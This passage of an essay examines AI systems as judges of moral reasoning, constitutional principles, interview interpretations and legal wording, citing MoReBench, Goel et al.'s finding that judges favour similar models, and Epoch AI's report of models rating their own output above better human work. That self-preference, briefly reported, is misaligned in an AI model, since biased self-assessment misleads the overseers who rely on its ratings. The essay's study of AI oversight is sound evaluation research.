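One way around this is to grade the reasoning instead of the conclusion. MoReBench, a test that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 grading criteria. Experts in moral philosophy wrote a rubric for each scenario, listing what a good answer should include or avoid, such as a consideration to mention or a trade-off to weigh.

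An invented example shows what such a score measures. A nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, no harm results, and the nurse asks an AI system whether to tell the patient. Two answers get these marks:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A: "Tell the patient" | Answer B: "Report it, but don't tell the patient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the patient's right to know | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Considers whether telling could cause needless fear | +2 | 2 | 2 |
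| Considers how to prevent a repeat | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests altering the medical record | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 6 |

Both answers get full marks but give opposite advice. That is reasonable for a test of moral reasoning, since thoughtful people might defend either answer, but the nurse still has to choose between them. Choosing the scoring criteria also involves a moral judgement, because someone who thought the patient's right outweighed everything else would have added a criterion that answer B fails.

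Chiu and colleagues found that a model's results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well it did on MoReBench. This counts against Shulman's plan to choose an AI adviser by its record on questions with verifiable answers, but it isn't decisive, because models that scored badly on the rubrics may have reached good conclusions through shorter reasoning. The models also tended to reason better within a simple form of utilitarianism and Kant's ethics than within other moral theories. A person who asked one of them for neutral help with a dilemma might not notice that it favoured these theories.

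### Quoting a principle and applying it

AI companies also write moral principles for their models. In a method called constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its answers according to a written list of principles, and developers train it on the results. The principles have to be general enough to cover millions of conversations. One principle is to prefer whatever is "less risky for humanity in the long run".

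*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses an experiment in which He and colleagues asked several AI judges to apply the rules from Anthropic's constitution to the same scenarios. The judges often disagreed, and in 85% of the scenarios they disagreed on what would benefit humanity.

How striking this is depends on how many judges there were and what counted as disagreement. If one dissenter is enough, ten judges that each independently depart from the common view 15% of the time will disagree in about 80% of scenarios. But all the judges read the same words, so the words alone did not determine their answers.

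Suppose the principle is "choose the less harmful response", and a student asks an AI system to reproduce a page of *Der Giftpilz* for an essay on Nazi propaganda. One AI judge might quote the principle and conclude that the system should refuse, because the page spreads antisemitism. Another might quote the same principle and conclude that the system should help, because students who never see propaganda are worse at recognising it. Both judges quote the principle accurately, but each adds a view about which harm matters more that isn't in the principle.

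A more detailed principle helps only up to a point. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has an unclear boundary. "Harmful" could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a definition can settle which is meant. But if the definition says "emotional harm", somebody still has to decide how upset a reader must be before it counts, and would also have to decide how to apply any further rule about that threshold. Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park has the same problem, because it is unclear whether roller skates count as vehicles.

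He et al. would tighten the rules until the judges agree. Gur-Arieh et al. object that the disagreement reflects several defensible moral positions, and that removing it would only hide the choice between them. They would be more worried if every judge had agreed, because people might then mistake a contested reading for the only possible one. Their objection seems right for "humanity's benefit". If the rule is that a model must never give out someone's home address, disagreement is more likely to be a mistake, and tightening the rule is the sensible response.

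### What one AI judge marked down

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five models each wrote one sentence per excerpt about what the speaker was trying to express, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all 3,560 interpretations.

People rated only 60, 12 per model, with three trained raters for each. The raters' individual scores agreed only moderately (about 0.5, where 1 is perfect), so Han and colleagues used averages, which were more reliable. The AI judge and the people ranked the five models in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.60), but with five models this could easily be chance.

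Han and colleagues conclude that AI judges are good enough to eliminate the weakest models. Their evidence is that both rankings had the same two models at the bottom, though in a different order. Two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two one time in ten. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, which takes little interpretive skill to notice.

The individual disagreements are more informative. These are the four that Han and colleagues give as examples, with both scores out of 5 and the quotations shortened:

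| What the speaker said | The model's interpretation | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "Because it gave me a negative" | The speaker found the unreliable system frustrating | 4.22 | 2.00 |
| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker describes long experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |
| "So we're talking about a PD that" | The interviewee discusses professional development | 2.44 | 5.00 |

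The AI judge marked down the first interpretation because it introduced information "not explicitly stated". Nobody in the interview said "I am astonished", but most listeners would have understood it. The judge applied a very literal standard of groundedness, and it gave full marks to a sentence that stayed close to the topic but explained nothing. Han and colleagues picked these cases because the scores were so far apart, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

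The teachers were alive, so the researchers could have asked them what they meant, which historians of the eighteenth century can't do with their subjects. The teachers' answers would have been a better standard than either set of ratings. Speakers can misremember their motives or make them sound better, but the answers would at least have been independent of the raters.

More evidence can help an AI judge too. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge that sees only the material it is given from one that can search for more, run checks and revise its view before deciding. The second kind could look up a teacher's earlier remarks or find out what "PD" stands for. The survey reports uneven gains from such systems on existing tests. Looking things up would probably not have helped with "oh my god, that's a lot", where the judge had the words but didn't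 draw the inference.

A judge's standard matters even more if developers train other models on its scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at the company Scale AI did this for medical and scientific questions that no program could mark. An AI judge checked each answer against a rubric written for that question. If *w* is the weight of each criterion and *c* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is:

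reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Models trained this way did better on a test of health advice than models trained on a single overall mark from an AI judge. A rubric makes the judge's task more definite, and a doctor can read it and object. But if the rubric included "stays faithful to the source" and the judge applied it as literally as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, the model would learn to stop pointing out that people were astonished or frustrated.

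### Judges with the same blind spots

Using several AI judges would help if they made different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

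similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answered 80% of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly and their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and they would pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases, or about 1.3% of all questions. They would therefore agree on about 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57, on a scale where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means complete agreement.

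Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

The calculation requires each model's accuracy, so it works only on questions with known answers. If five AI judges agree that *Der Giftpilz* was part of an escalation, the formula can't distinguish a shared insight from a shared mistake. The best anyone can do is measure the models' similarity on questions about dates and authorship and assume that it also holds for questions of interpretation.

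The research organisation Epoch AI reported a cruder problem in November 2026: models tested on tasks from its own work rated their own output above better human work. The Stanford professors also preferred AI answers, which complicates any simple correction. An AI judge that chooses the AI's answer may be biased or may be right, and finding out takes people who can assess the work without knowing who produced it. Epoch AI's staff could do that for their own research. But two historians might disagree about which essay on the causes of a war was better, and it would then be hard to prove that an AI judge had unfairly favoured its own.

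### One reading or several

In asking about "landscaping", Newsom assumed that the word had one ordinary meaning and that a model could supply it. The tests of wording and of agreement with laypeople give reason to doubt that a model can do so, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues question the assumption of a single meaning. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model gives only one of a word's several legitimate readings, so that people skip the arguments by which they normally settle what it means.

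In one example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue in 2023 instead of having people review each book. The Bible contains passages that might count, but a librarian given only a "yes" or "no" would not learn from the answer that it is a borderline case. If the district keeps the list and other schools copy it, one reading of the law can become standard without anyone having argued for it.

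People routinely settle the meaning of ambiguous words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it is different when a model does so, because one system answers so many people, users tend to treat a confident reply as final, and there is often nobody to appeal to. A court that reads a statute badly, by contrast, has to give reasons, and a later court can reject them.

Their argument is conceptual, and they illustrate the harms more than they measure them. *Snell* is a fairly weak illustration because Newsom published his questions, discussed the dangers and did not decide the case on the chatbot's answer, so other lawyers had plenty of material to dispute. Openness also has drawbacks, since a person who wants to know whether a policy covers trampolines before installing one gains little from hearing that the question is rich and contested.

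Some decisions also need a single answer, such as whether an insurer pays a claim or a library removes a book. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. But a court can reach one result while acknowledging several readings, and sometimes the result depends on acknowledging them. American courts generally resolve a genuine ambiguity in an insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote the policy. If ordinary readers split 55 to 45 against cover, a chatbot that reports only "not covered" matches the majority but omits the disagreement that might win the case for the policyholder.

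One remedy that Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest is to show several readings side by side, with brief reasons for each. For the trampoline, a chatbot might produce something like this:

| Reading of "landscaping" | Support | Difficulty | Is the trampoline covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping land and growing plants | Trees, shrubs and grass are the standard examples | Most people would include a garden path | Probably not |
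| Altering an outdoor space for looks or use | ChatGPT's own definition, which includes fences and water features | It might also include a tennis court | Yes |
| Whatever landscapers normally do for customers | The insurer knew which trade it was insuring | Someone has to find out how often landscapers install trampolines | It depends on the evidence |

A judge could use this table without accepting any of its readings. The third reading is the most helpful because it points to evidence the parties could collect. However, a model can make a silly reading look respectable by giving it a row. Requiring a passage or an example of real usage for each reading would remove some silly readings, though a reader would still have to judge how good the support was.

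Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose using models' sensitivity to wording to identify borderline cases in online content moderation. Their system applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each post and sends the post to a person when the verdicts differ. This would work well if verdicts varied mostly on cases that divide people. In the insurance tests, though, much of the variation came from negatives and the format of the question, and flagging those cases would waste reviewers' time.

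The insurance survey could show whether models recognise real disagreement. Researchers would ask a model to predict what share of ordinary readers would say each loss was covered, and score it by the squared difference between its prediction and the survey result. For Belinda's bath of paint, where the survey found 17%, a prediction of 20% would have an error of 0.0009 and a prediction of 90% an error of 0.53. On a dispute that split people 55 to 45, a model would do best by predicting 55% and would do worse if it were certain of either answer.
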